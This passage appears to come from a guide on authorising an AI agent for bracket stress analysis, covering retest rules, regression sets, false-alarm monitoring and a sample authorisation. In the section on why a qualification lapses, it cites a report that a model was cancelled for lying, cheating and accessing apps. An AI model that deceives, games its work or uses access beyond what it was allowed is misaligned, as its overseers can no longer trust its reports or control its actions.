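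The person who authorises the agent and the engineer who approves a bracket have different responsibilities. PEGNL expects firms to set policies on approved tools, check the quality of AI output and audit their systems regularly. The authorisation should therefore name one person who is responsible for the scope and the evidence, and state that the reviewing engineer is responsible for each bracket. Both need the authority to stop the agent.

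Guidance differs on whether engineers should tell the client about AI use. PEGNL requires engineers to disclose AI use that materially influences their work. NSPE finds no duty to disclose unless the contract requires it, but recommends considering disclosure when AI plays a significant part.

### Why a qualification lapses

The firm's evidence covers one configuration doing one kind of work, so it loses value when either changes. The model can change quickly. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so it was planning to release a successor within weeks of that launch. A firm that moved to each new model would never complete 59 reviewed jobs on the same one.

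Not every change requires a full retest. FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug development suggests repeating some of the original tests, depending on how large a change is and how it affects performance. Manufacturers can also agree with the agency in advance on which changes they may make without asking first. The bracket firm can put similar rules in its authorisation:

| What changes | What the firm repeats |
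|---|---|
| Language model | The whole trial, including new jobs in parallel |
| Instructions | The regression set, plus new problems that test the changed rule |
| Tools or permissions | The regression set, plus tests of what the agent does with its new access |
| Solver | About 20 saved models in both versions, to compare the stresses, then a few complete jobs |
| Type of job | A new trial for that type; the old evidence still covers the old jobs |
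| Nothing that anyone knows of | The regression set every three months |

A **regression set** is a small group of problems that the firm reruns to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The firm could build one from its 15 practice jobs and a few archived jobs it didn't use in the trial. It should include at least one problem for each serious failure in the failure table.

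A small set finds large problems but often misses small ones. If the test problems resemble the firm's real work, these are the chances of seeing at least one failure:

| Share of jobs that the change breaks | 20 regression problems | All 107 archived and constructed trial problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 33% | 88% |

A regression set is reasonable after a small change to the instructions, because most of the configuration is the same and the engineers know where to look for errors. A new language model could behave differently at any step, so passing 20 familiar problems is weak evidence that it is safe. The old model can stay in use during the new model's trial if the developer still offers it. If the developer withdraws it first, the engineers have to do the analyses themselves until the new model passes.

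The three-monthly run is meant to catch the effects of changes that nobody announced. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent's reliability can degrade unnoticed as databases, data formats and software libraries change around it.

### False alarms as an early warning

The firm's jobs can also become less like those in the trial, for example because a new customer draws load arrows differently. Tracking false alarms, as ENIQ advises, can help the firm notice this in time. When inspection software is given data unlike its training data, it is likely to miss more flaws and report more that don't exist. Most of the metal in a plant has no flaws, so there are far more opportunities for false alarms than for misses, and an increase in false alarms is likely to show up first.

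The same reasoning applies to the bracket agent. Of the firm's 48 new brackets a year, about 43 are strong enough and five are too weak. A false alarm could be a report that a sound bracket fails, a question whose answer is already on the drawing, or a refusal to do a job within the scope. The engineer who reviews the reports can easily count these.

Suppose the agent raised a false alarm in 5% of its trial jobs. If nothing has changed, the chance of three or more false alarms in the next 12 jobs is about 2%, so three would be a good reason to stop and investigate. If the true rate had risen to 25%, that chance would be 61%.

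This warning doesn't work for every fault. If the agent starts treating the whole back face of each bracket as fixed, it will underestimate the stress and raise fewer false alarms than before. The firm should therefore also look into any unusual drop in false alarms, and keep running its regression set.

### The bracket agent's authorisation

The agent has now passed its trial, and the chief engineer authorises it for full review. All the details below are invented.

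| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The agent may analyse brackets under full review. An engineer must approve every report before the firm uses it. |
| Valid | 11 January to 10 July 2027. The agent then stops unless the chief engineer renews this authorisation. |
| Configuration | Language model version 3.2, instructions dated 2 October 2026, solver version 11.4, meshing program version 2.0. The agent keeps no notes between jobs. |
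| Permitted jobs | Linear static stress analysis of one-piece machined brackets in 6061-T6 or 7075-T6 aluminium, with arms 4 to 12 mm thick, one to three steady forces of up to 3,000 N each, and two to four bolts |
| Permitted inputs | A complete drawing, and a load table that an engineer has checked |
| Permitted actions | Read drawings and past jobs, write and run scripts in its own folder, run the solver and ask questions. It may not change drawings, contact customers or use the internet. |
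| Evidence | Ordinary jobs: 31 of 32 correct. Weak brackets: 59 of 59. Textbook arms: 6 of 6. Feature pairs: 9 of 9. Incomplete jobs: 7 of 8. Jobs outside the scope: 5 of 5. No "never allowed" error in 333 runs. |
| Known limitations | The agent could still miss up to 5% of weak brackets (95% confidence). It once reported a meaningless peak at a sharp corner. It once assumed the T6 temper and said so, instead of asking. The trial included no drawings in inches. |
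| Checks before the analysis | A script rejects drawings in inches and drawings without a temper or load direction. The engineer writes down the loads and supports and calculates the bending stress by hand. |
| Checks after the analysis | A script measures the area and position of the supports. The engineer compares the report with their own notes, looks up the source of every input and judges any peak at a sharp corner. |
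| Load test | A technician tests the first bracket of any design that will hold a pump above a place where people work, using the loads on the drawing. |
| Return to parallel running | After any "never allowed" error. The engineers also recheck earlier reports for the same mistake. |
| Pause and investigate | After three false alarms in 12 jobs, an unusual drop in false alarms, or a failure in the three-monthly regression run |
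| Changes | A new language model needs a full trial. For other changes, the firm follows its retest table before the agent resumes work. |
| Responsible people | The chief engineer answers for this authorisation, and the reviewing engineer for each bracket. Either may stop the agent at any time. |
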